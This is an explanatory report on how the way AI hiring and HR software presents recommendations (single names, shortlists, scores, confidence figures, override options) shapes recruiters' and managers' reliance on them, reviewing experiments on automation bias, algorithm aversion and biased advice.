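# How the presentation of AI recommendations affects HR decisions: single answers, option ranges, displayed confidence and overrides

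## What HR decision-makers see and what it means to rely on it

Human resources (HR) departments decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or give a raise, and many now use software that first produces a recommendation. A recommendation is any output that indicates what to do or whom to prefer, whether it is a name, a list, a score or a range. The decision-maker is the recruiter, HR specialist or manager who sees the recommendation and then makes or confirms the decision. Whoever designs the screen chooses whether it shows one answer or several, whether it shows how sure the system is, and how easy it is to disagree. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation.

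How much those design choices matter depends on how much the recommendation influences the decision, and that influence is hard to measure.

### From application to decision

Hiring is a series of decisions, which *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides into five stages. An employer designs the job and sets its requirements. Recruiters then source candidates by advertising or by approaching people directly. They screen the applications against the requirements and interview the people who pass. Finally, someone, often the manager of the team with the vacancy, chooses who gets the offer.

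Surati and colleagues catalogued the hiring software that recruiters mentioned to them and found AI functions at every stage except the offer. The most common function, used in sourcing, is searching and filtering databases of possible candidates, which software did long before ChatGPT. LinkedIn Recruiter is typical. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the recruiter enters a query, a job posting or a profile of an ideal candidate, and the system turns it into criteria and returns a ranked list. At screening, software compares each résumé with the job description and produces a match percentage or a pass/fail verdict. Some employers add tests at this stage, such as questionnaires, recorded video answers, or games from which software infers how a person solves problems. Vendors also sell software that scores interviews automatically, but the recruiters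 in the 2026 study didn't mention using it. They used AI to write interview questions and summarise candidates' answers.

That study is the best available picture of current practice. Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT. The recruiters felt in charge ("I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one), but their accounts of daily work were less reassuring. One had ChatGPT calculate the percentage match between a résumé and a job description and called the result "a helpful tip". Another let an AI filter remove applicants and saw no need to double-check its rejections. A third used an AI agent that screened résumés on its own, and she moved the 15% it approved to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control, reasoning that she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. But a recruiter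 who opens only the approved résumés doesn't see the applicants the bot rejected.

AI can also influence HR decisions without recommending anyone, and this is harder to see than an explicit recommendation, which people can identify and test. A recruitment director described a team that used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing that item seven did not belong on it, and so ranked candidates wrongly.

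These interviews show how such things happen but provide little evidence of how often. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, recruited 19 of their 22 participants that way, and included only people who already used generative AI in hiring. The participants also described their own conduct from memory.

Software also makes recommendations about people after they are hired. It can turn sales figures, attendance records or colleagues' reviews into a proposed performance rating, list employees who look ready for promotion, suggest a bonus, or flag someone for a warning. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management*, noted that companies such as Amazon and IBM had begun to hire, train and even dismiss people based on algorithmic decisions, and that Amazon workers had sued over dismissals without human involvement. A manager rating an employee has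 watched that person work, so she can compare the software's recommendation with her own view. A recruiter facing several hundred résumés may have no view of a candidate before seeing the software's recommendation.

### The model and the screen

The software has two parts. The model takes in data and produces an estimate, and the presentation turns that estimate into what the decision-maker sees. People who argue about whether "the AI" is good at hiring usually mean the model, but the decision-maker interacts only with the presentation.

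Suppose five people apply for a job, and a model gives each a fit score, a number for how well the candidate matches the job. Applicant A gets 84, B gets 82, C gets 80, D gets 74 and E gets 69. Here are four screens a designer could build from those scores.

| Screen | What the decision-maker sees | What the screen omits |
|---|---|---|
| One name | Recommended: A | The other applicants and every score |
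| Unordered shortlist | Recommended: B, C, A (in random order) | The scores, the order, and D and E |
| Ranked list with scores | A 84, B 82, C 80, D 74, E 69 | How large a gap has to be before it means anything |
| One name with a confidence level | Recommended: A. Confidence: 65% | The other applicants and every score |

The model's calculations are the same in all four cases. A recruiter who sees only A's name cannot tell that B scored two points lower. The shortlist presents A, B and C as equals and excludes D because somebody decided to show three names. The ranked list shows the most information, but it also encourages the recruiter to treat the gap between 84 and 82 as a real difference, which it may not be.

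The 84 is a fit score, which describes how well the applicant matches the job. The 65% on the last screen is displayed confidence, the system's stated certainty that its recommendation is right. Whether that figure is believable depends on its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The figure is also ambiguous, which a designer can easily overlook. It could mean the chance that A will do well in this job or the chance that A is the best of the five, and a system could reasonably give 65% to one and 30% to the other.

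The same split applies to decisions after hiring. If a model estimates that a 4% raise fits an employee's record, the screen can show "4%", "3% to 5%", or "4%" with a confidence level.

### Reliance, agreement, trust and compliance

Reliance is the effect of a recommendation on a decision. A recruiter might read all five applications, prefer candidate A, and then see that the system recommends A. She agrees with the recommendation, but it may not have affected her decision. Her colleague might prefer candidate C, see the same recommendation, and switch to A. The employer's records would show that both recruiters accepted the recommendation. A vendor's report that recruiters accept 90% of recommendations therefore provides very little evidence of influence, since a system that always confirmed what recruiters already thought would have a 100% acceptance rate.

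For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the recommendation, given that it differs from her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also measures reliance only in disagreements, because nobody can infer it from the outcome when person and software agree from the start. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves out the effects that agreement itself can have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The recruiter who already preferred A might have read B's application a second time if the software had shown no recommendation.

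Studies use "reliance" in different senses, so readers have to check which one a study uses. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any following or overriding of a recommendation, whatever the person thought beforehand.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and either can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also play a part. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*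 (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed it, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A satisfaction survey among recruiters is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they act on recommendations.

Compliance is following a recommendation because a rule, target or superior requires it. For example, a manager who must justify every override in writing to the regional director may accept a pay figure that she neither trusts nor agrees with. This counts as reliance in the behavioural sense because the recommendation changes her decision, but the cause is organisational, so a better model or clearer screen would not remove it.

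### Decide, see the advice, decide again

The standard way to measure reliance is to have people make a decision on their own, show them the recommendation, and have them decide again. Schemmer and colleagues took this procedure from older research on human advisers and based two measures on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found some version of the procedure in 20.

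Suppose a recruiter decides whether to invite each of 100 applicants to interview, and assume for now that somebody knows the right decision for each one.

| Recruiter's first decision | Recommendation | Cases | What the recruiter did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switched in 14, kept her own decision in 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Held firm in 6, switched in 9 |
| Right | Right | 55 | No change |
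| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | No change |

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the 65 cases of initial agreement and compute one ratio from each kind of disagreement. When the recruiter was wrong and the advice was right, she switched in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%, which they call relative AI reliance. When she was right and the advice was wrong, she kept her own decision in 6 of 15 cases, or 40%, which is her relative self-reliance. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both. She fell short through under-reliance, rejecting correct advice in 6 of 20 cases (30%), and over-reliance, following wrong advice in 9 of 15 (60%).

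Readers need to consider the two ratios together. When the software disagreed with this recruiter, she switched to its recommendation 70% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, so she was only slightly better at spotting good advice than someone who switched at random. On her own she got 70 of the 100 decisions right, and the software got 75 right. Her final decisions were also right in 75 cases (55 plus 14 plus 6), the same result she would have had by accepting every recommendation unread. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when person and software together do better than either alone, so she just misses their standard.

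Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate the errors the recruiter made by following the software too often from those she made by following it in the wrong cases. She followed it in 23 of the 35 disagreements, a reliance level of 66%. Someone with perfect discernment would have followed it in exactly the 20 cases where it was right, and got all 35 correct. If that person had to follow it 23 times, she would accept the 20 good recommendations and 3 bad ones, and get 32 right. The real recruiter got 20 right. So of the 15 correct decisions she missed, following too often explains 3, and following in the wrong cases explains 12. Guo and colleagues' own benchmark is less demanding, because it credits the ideal decision-maker only with what can be inferred from the available information, and applications don't contain everything relevant. Even so, a screen that only made this recruiter more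 sceptical would fix the smaller problem, following too often.

Studies calculate "over-reliance" with different formulas, so their percentages can't be compared without checking the denominator. For the recruiter's decisions in the same table, Schemmer and colleagues' formula gives 60%. Raees and Papangelis list one that divides the same 9 cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 26%. They also describe an older approach, used in about 10 of their 22 studies, that ignores the first decision and counts every wrong recommendation the person ended up agreeing with. This adds the 10 cases in which the first decision and the recommendation were both wrong, giving 19 of 25, or 76%.

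In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with software advice that was right for half of the reviews they saw. Those who got the advice without an explanation switched to it in only 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where it was wrong. This pattern is roughly the reverse of the imaginary recruiter's. People can rely on advice too much or too little, and results from one task are a weak guide to another, including following hiring recommendations.

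The procedure is also an imperfect fit for HR work. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and that people who do make one may stick to it. The recruiter who accepted the bot's 15% without question had no earlier decision of her own to compare with her final one. An employer could instead show recommendations to a randomly chosen group of recruiters, hide them from the rest, and compare the two groups' decisions. This would measure the average effect of the recommendations but wouldn't identify which individual decisions they changed. Another weakness is that in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, who bring no professional experience to the task and have no team to answer to if the hire goes badly.

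### Automation bias

Over-reliance is an outcome in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it against other available information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which combines the cause with the outcome. It is better to separate them because even a careful recruiter who checks everything can follow a wrong recommendation if the résumé itself is misleading. Recruiters who check nothing can also appear to perform well as long as the software happens to be right.

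The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. In hiring, a recruiter commits an error of commission when she invites someone whom the software wrongly rated highly. She commits an error of omission when the software leaves a strong applicant off the shortlist and she doesn't look for them. The review also covers complacency, a lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. These findings are not specific to hiring, but a recruiter with a dozen vacancies also has many tasks competing for her attention.

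*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study pasted AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts existed, but it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review them. In the strong form, people follow the system even though they know the contrary evidence. For example, a manager might read the transcript, know that the candidate answered well, and still go along with an unfavorable summary. A prominent link to the transcript might help with the weak form, but it wouldn't help with the strong form because the manager has already read the transcript.

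### What counts as right

Every percentage in the worked example depends on knowing the correct answers. The hotel-review experiment had them because crowd workers wrote the fake reviews on request. Some hiring questions also have a correct answer, such as whether an applicant holds the required nursing licence. But there is no agreed correct answer to the central question of who should get the job.

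One difficulty is that people judge a hire's success by different criteria. Suppose the employer hires A, who brings in more sales than anyone else, quarrels with the whole team and leaves after eleven months. The sales director and the team leader will disagree about whether A was a good hire, and neither will be factually wrong. Performance ratings are not a neutral way to settle the disagreement, because office politics distorts them, as Park and colleagues describe. Subordinates do extra work to win a superior's favour, and colleagues agree to praise one another or to mark down the same person. A model trained on these ratings learns to predict them, including the distortions. Park and colleagues also argue that no objective definition of fairness will satisfy everyone with a stake in the decision, so adding fairness to the criteria does not produce agreement either.

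Even an employer with a single, settled measure of success never sees rejected applicants at work. If A does badly, the recommendation may still have been right, since B and C might have done worse. If the recruiter overrides the software, hires C, and C does well, the override looks right, though A might have done better still. An employer that hires only people who score 80 or more will in time learn which of them disappoint, but nothing about how people like E, with a score of 69, would have performed. Because mistaken rejections don't show up in its records, an employer that judges its software by those records will tend to think better of the software's rejections than it has reason to.

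Researchers can create a substitute answer key by writing fictional applications in which one candidate clearly meets the stated requirements and another does not, or by asking a panel of experienced recruiters to rank the files in advance. Each method gives a definite answer, but only to the narrower question of whether people notice a planted flaw or agree with the panel. Some measures in HR experiments need no answer key. Researchers and employers can simply count how often people change their decision after seeing a recommendation, though they would need to know who should have got the job to tell whether the changes made the decisions better.

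## How closely people follow hiring recommendations

How closely people follow hiring recommendations varies between experiments. In one, people favoured the same racial group as the software up to 90% of the time. In another, HR and banking professionals picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of these experiments varied the advice and kept the rest of the screen the same, so they give a baseline for judging the design choices in later sections.

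### Ticks, crosses and equally qualified applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Washington experiment behind the 90% figure. The results cover 528 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read a short job description, such as one for a nurse practitioner or a housekeeper, and the résumés of five male applicants, and had four minutes to choose three to interview. Two applicants were White, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The résumés signalled this through names and memberships of student or ethnic associations. The researchers had pre-tested the work histories so that these four applicants were about equally qualified. The fifth applicant had a résumé for a different occupation, included to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

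A green check marked each applicant the AI recommended, and a red cross marked the others. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. Participants first chose without advice, then saw three sets of recommendations in random order. Neutral advice recommended one White applicant and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice leaned towards White applicants about as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or towards the other group just as often.

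Anyone who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to choose two from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, the table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which two of the three applicants chosen were White.

| Advice | AI favoured White applicants | Participants favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
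| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, participants sided with severely biased advice about 85% of the time.

The applicants were equally good, so following the advice never meant interviewing a worse one. Recruiters with an obvious favourite might have resisted the advice more. But ties and near-ties are common in hiring, and breaking them all in the same direction does harm. When 90% of shortlists favour White applicants by two to one, a White applicant has a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified applicant from the other group has a 55% chance, compared with about 75% for both without advice.

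The recommendations influenced even participants who had a low opinion of them. Participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice went against those applicants. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant, choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes about who holds which jobs, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that stereotypical bias is easier to notice. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the recommendations only after making their choices.

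Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told HRD in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But even the severe version was hard to spot, because each participant saw it only once, as two ticks beside two names, which could easily have been a coincidence. A recruiter would need to see many such screens, and keep count, to recognise a pattern.

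The experiment also included an implicit association test, which used reaction speed in a timed sorting task to measure how strongly people linked race with social status. Participants who took the test before choosing applicants made about 13% more choices that ran against stereotypes, such as favouring Black applicants for well-paid jobs, than those who took it afterwards. This is weak support for using the test as training. The order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the specific comparisons was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The effect also did not depend detectably on what the AI recommended, so the test may have changed which applicants people preferred without making them less inclined to follow the AI.

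The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, refers to recruiters, but the 90% figure comes from online workers. About four in ten reported a little experience of hiring or managing people. Some did not read closely, and the researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because participants had chosen the unqualified applicant. They dropped more because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first wave, which left 1,526. Professional recruiters might read more carefully, at least until they tire from reading many résumés.

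### Some mistakes are easier to accept

How far people follow wrong advice also depends on which model produced it. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Each worker read eight short biographies and picked the four people in a given occupation, for example the teachers in a mix of teachers and professors. Every biography had a correct answer, but the task tested reading more than judgement of talent.

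Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a deep neural network, a simpler "bag of words" model that uses which words occur but not their order, or a program that chose at random. The screen looked the same in every case and showed no reasons for the recommendations.

Without help, workers found 52% to 61% of the right people, depending on the occupation. The two trained models found 78% to 89% on their own. Workers who saw the neural network's advice found 61% to 70%, and those who saw the simpler model's advice found 66% to 75%. The advice helped, but workers lost much of its benefit by overriding it when it was right.

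When the simpler model was wrong about someone, workers still agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Workers' decisions also reflected the simpler model's gender bias more closely. That model was 16 percentage points better at finding male surgeons than female ones, and so were the workers who used it. Workers without help had a gap of 6 points, which could have been chance. The neural network had a gap of 7 points, but among its users the gap was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

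Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's word associations easier to understand, but this is a guess, because workers saw only its recommendations. Overall, the two models matched unaided human choices about equally often, though the simpler model's mistakes may still have seemed more plausible to people. Whatever the cause, an employer can find out how much bias will reach its shortlists only by testing the model with people using it.

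### Why better advice can lower effort

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advert presented the task as ordinary client work. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so each decision had a correct answer.

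Recruiters worked either without software or with software that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with software knew how accurate it was. The recruiters practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results come from the other 32.

Dell'Acqua expected better software to make people less careful, and set out the reasoning in a simple model. A recruiter can accept what the software indicates, or she can pay a cost in time and effort to check. The model assumes that checking always produces the right answer, so she checks whenever her risk of being wrong is greater than the cost. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, checking costs her a fifth of what a correct decision is worth, and the software gives an applicant a score of 0.7 out of 1. Her estimate of the chance that the applicant is qualified is then

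0.7^(a−1) / (0.7^(a−1) + 0.3^(a−1)),

where *a* is the software's precision. If *a* is 2, she is 70% sure. A 30% risk of error is worth more than the 20% cost, so she checks and gets the answer right. If *a* is 3, the same score makes her 84% sure. Checking is no longer worth the effort, so she accepts the applicant and is wrong in 16% of such cases. The software has improved and her decisions have got worse. The problem disappears at both extremes, because she always checks useless software and never needs to check perfect software.

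The next table shows what the recruiters did. The figures for groups with software are approximate because they combine Dell'Acqua's regression estimates with the average for the group without software.

| Software's accuracy | Decisions that followed the software | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
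| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weakest software spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with no software, which fits the theory, though they did not open significantly more of the applicant's details. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker software did better only when Dell'Acqua also rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones, and even then the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

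"Falling asleep at the wheel" is also a misleading description of the group with 85% accurate software. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time, 11 points more often than the recruiters in this group were. Their main problem was overriding good advice. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that effort guarantees a correct answer, but these recruiters got only 72% right on their own. The 53% in the table is also lower than expected. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and software that is right 75% of the time would agree on about 61% of applications if their mistakes were independent. Either some recruiters were resisting the weaker software or the regression estimate differs substantially from the raw share.

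The benefit of the weaker software came mostly from recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience. These recruiters gained less from the near-perfect software, about 11 points compared with 17 for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the software makes mistakes but hurts when it doesn't.

### Trusting the expert and following the software

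*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an experiment in France in which 694 professionals who screen job applications compared two résumés for an HR manager's job. One résumé fitted the job description and the other was clearly less suitable. Some participants saw no recommendation. The rest saw a recommendation for either the right résumé or the wrong one, which came from the head of a recruitment agency or from a fictional product called HR Predict.

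The professionals who took part said they trusted the human expert more than the software, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when the expert was wrong. But they followed the software's wrong advice more often. Without a recommendation, 35.8% ranked the less suitable résumé first, compared with 40% after wrong advice from the expert and 55.4% after wrong advice from the software. The software's bad advice therefore changed the outcome for roughly one participant in five, while the expert's had no clear effect. Good advice from the software didn't measurably improve the scores participants gave.

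Because the study included a group that saw no advice, this is good evidence that the advice influenced participants, but it doesn't prove automation bias. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux point out that participants may have thought the software had detected something in the résumés that they had missed. A recruiter who reasons this way has read the evidence and mistakenly decided that the software's assessment was better than their own. In an exploratory analysis, participants with more recruitment experience were more likely to follow the software's bad advice.

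### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software's advice in favour of human judgement, even when the software is more accurate. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux cite earlier research in which people preferred human forecasts to an algorithm's even when the humans also made errors. They expected recruiters to show the same preference, but it appeared only in what the recruiters said about trust.

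The largest experiment in this group, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, did find aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from HR and half from banking. Members of the public had already played the applicants by adding up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. The HR professionals chose whom to "hire" from each of 12 pairs of these applicants and were paid according to how many sums one of their hires had solved. The bankers chose borrowers in a similar game about repaying money.

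A third of the professionals had no software, a third had "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had "generic" software that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants how their software treated these characteristics, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen listed each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview rating, with plus and minus signs beside each item and an overall grade at the bottom.

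Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned significantly more by following the software every time. They followed the fair version of the software no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants were averse to algorithms.

But the software still influenced who got chosen. Without it, participants tended to favour women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version participants discriminated against women and Italians. Recommendations that change only a small share of decisions can still produce discrimination if they always favour the same group. According to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), overseers were "just as likely" to follow the AI whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness.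 That is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that people usually followed both versions, when they followed neither very often.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic software more when it matched their own preferences. These people may have agreed with the software rather than relied on it, since the study's analysis found that personal preferences affected choices about equally with and without software.

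In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals gave sensible reasons for caution. They were happy to let software analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least happy to let it judge soft qualities such as those seen in an interview. They also disliked getting no feedback on whether the AI or their own decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

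Resistance can also depend on whether the advice is welcome. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment on performance ratings by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys ("Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell..."). When managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm, they put protecting working relationships first, and the bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove came back. This pressure may be weaker in hiring, because a recruiter will probably never meet the applicants she rejects, while a manager has to keep working with an employee who gets a harsh rating.

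A small experiment on discipline points against that reasoning, which implies that managers should resist advice to punish people most of all. Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, gave 76 people five workplace scenarios in which a biased algorithm issued strict recommendations for disciplinary action. The recommendations appeared to influence their decisions. Bartosiak and Modlinski call this "algorithmic conformism", meaning that people accept recommendations that raise moral dilemmas or harm employees. The experiment was exploratory, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Participants also didn't have to work with the employees afterwards, as real managers often would.

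### Why the results differ

The difference between professionals and online workers doesn't fully explain these results. Online workers may follow software more readily because they know less about hiring and have less at stake. But the French professionals also followed bad advice, and the more experienced among them seem to have followed it more. In the University of Washington experiment, hiring experience made no detectable difference. The professionals in Germany and Italy mostly relied on their own judgment, as did many of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. None of these experiments gave the same task to professionals and online workers, so they can't show how much professional experience matters. This limits how far earlier findings can be applied to professionals, because most research on trust in selection tools had used students or general working adults, as Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux note.

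The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 90% is the share of shortlists that leaned towards the AI's favoured group, and the 55% is the share of pairs in which people picked the applicant with the better grade. Neither figure measures reliance, so it is fairer to compare people's choices with and without advice. Severe bias towards White applicants raised the share of shortlists favouring them by 41 points, from 49% to 90%, and wrong software advice in France raised the share of bad choices by about 20 points. Both effects are large, but the gap between them is smaller than the gap between 90% and 55%.

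The tasks also gave people different grounds for disagreeing with the recommendations. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four equally good applicants, four minutes and no strong reason to prefer anyone, so a green check could be enough to decide their choice. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants had stated which characteristics they valued and seen a table of their preferences before they saw any applicants. Their screen also showed the parts of each grade, so a participant who thought income irrelevant could see that it had raised an applicant's grade and discount it. Either feature could have made it easier to disagree, but the experiment did not vary them, so their effects are unknown.

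The studies also differ in feedback. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had practised with their software and knew how accurate it was, and they followed the more accurate versions more often. The professionals in Germany and Italy had no such practice. Most recruiters at work also get little feedback, so they have little chance to learn when the software is reliable.

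## One recommendation or several

A single recommendation presents one answer, such as one candidate or one pay figure. An option set presents two or more together, ranked or unranked. For the five applicants scored earlier, "Recommended: A" is a single recommendation, and the unranked shortlist of A, B and C is an option set.

The designer also decides whether the decision-maker can choose an option the software did not suggest. The possibilities for an annual raise are shown below.

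| | Form allows other figures | Form blocks other figures |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Suggests 4% | Accepts only 4% |
| Several answers | Suggests 3%, 4% and 5% | Offers a menu of 3%, 4% and 5% |

If a form accepts only the recommended figure, such as 4%, the manager is approving the software's decision rather than making one. Some experiments that vary the number of options also prevent participants from choosing anything the software didn't recommend, so their results combine the effects of the number of options and the restriction.

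The argument for showing several recommendations is that a single one becomes the default, that several prompt people to compare, and that comparing improves the decision. Each of these claims is plausible but fails in some settings.

### When one answer becomes the default

A default is the outcome that follows if the decision-maker does nothing more. A recommendation easily becomes the default when nobody has a view yet, as with the recruiter who let an AI agent choose whom to interview. But managers often have a plan before they see any recommendation. Their plan is then the default, and the recommendation has to persuade them to change it.

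Altinger, Maher and colleagues tested that situation with 402 US physicians in a randomised trial, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, published in November 2025. Each physician read two cases with a treatment plan already in place. In one, the plan was to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon, and the alternative was to try an anti-inflammatory drug as well as making the referral. In the other, the physician was ordering more of an opioid for a patient with back pain when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory instead. Half of the physicians saw one suitable drug in each case. The rest saw two in the hip case and two, three or four in the back case.

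| Case | Left the plan when offered one alternative | Left the plan when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

These are shares of decisions, not of physicians, because each physician decided twice. In the back case, two, three and four alternatives did about equally well (55%, 59% and 55%).

So the single suggestion was easier to ignore. Similarly, a manager who intends to promote her deputy could find it easier to ignore the name of one other employee than the names of two. This is a guess, because the trial involved neither HR nor AI.

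The result also contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment in which Redelmeier and Shafir gave physicians a version of the hip case. When one drug was available, 47% of the physicians chose it over the plain referral, but when two were available, only 28% chose either. Redelmeier and Shafir attributed this to the difficulty of choosing between two similar drugs, which led physicians to fall back on the existing plan. This is an example of choice overload, in which extra options make a decision so difficult that people choose badly or avoid choosing.

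Altinger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. Every option in the 1995 case included the referral, which may have made the comparison less clear. Earlier studies sampled only academic physicians in one state or province, while theirs covered 46 states. Doctors may also know more now about treating hip arthritis. No direct evidence supports these explanations, but an attempt to repeat the 1995 finding had already failed in 2006. The newer trial was also preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan in advance. The 1995 result is therefore a weak reason for showing managers only one option.

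The new trial measured whether physicians changed their plans, so it does not show that more options lead to better decisions. The researchers wrote the cases so that keeping the plan and changing it were both reasonable, and told physicians that there was no single right answer. Some of the changes could come from careless clicking, since someone who picks at random leaves the plan half of the time with one alternative and four-fifths of the time with four. But the results were flat from two alternatives to four, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

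A set of options can also become a default. In an experiment described below, people who saw three suggested answers picked one of them 94% to 99% of the time, although they could choose any answer on the full list. This was reasonable, because the screen showed how often the right answer was among the suggestions. A manager with a shortlist of three names usually has no such figure, but may still choose only from the shortlist.

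### What people compare

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few large experiments that directly compare one answer with several. The researchers asked 600 people recruited online to label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help, a quarter saw the model's top answer, a quarter saw its top ten, and a quarter saw a list whose length depended on how uncertain the model was. Everyone could search the full set of labels.

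People who saw one answer seem to have been the most likely to look beyond the display. When describing how they worked, about 60% of them mentioned using the search tree to find a better match, compared with 23% to 28% of those who saw several answers. On the undistorted photographs, 39% of the single-answer group took every label from the display, compared with 95% of the top-ten group. Part of that gap arises because a list of ten is more likely to include the label a person would have chosen anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that a list encourages people to compare the items on it and discourages them from looking for others. A manager shown three recommended candidates may compare them carefully without opening anyone else's application.

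People also differ in when they look at the list. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, distinguish using a set to verify a judgement from using it to constrain one. A recruiter who verifies reads the applications and settles on someone before checking whether that person is on the shortlist, while a recruiter who constrains starts from the shortlist and considers nobody else. Only the first recruiter has an independent view to compare with the software's. In the photograph experiment, 39% of the people with varying lists described starting from the predictions, and 23% described starting from their own impression.

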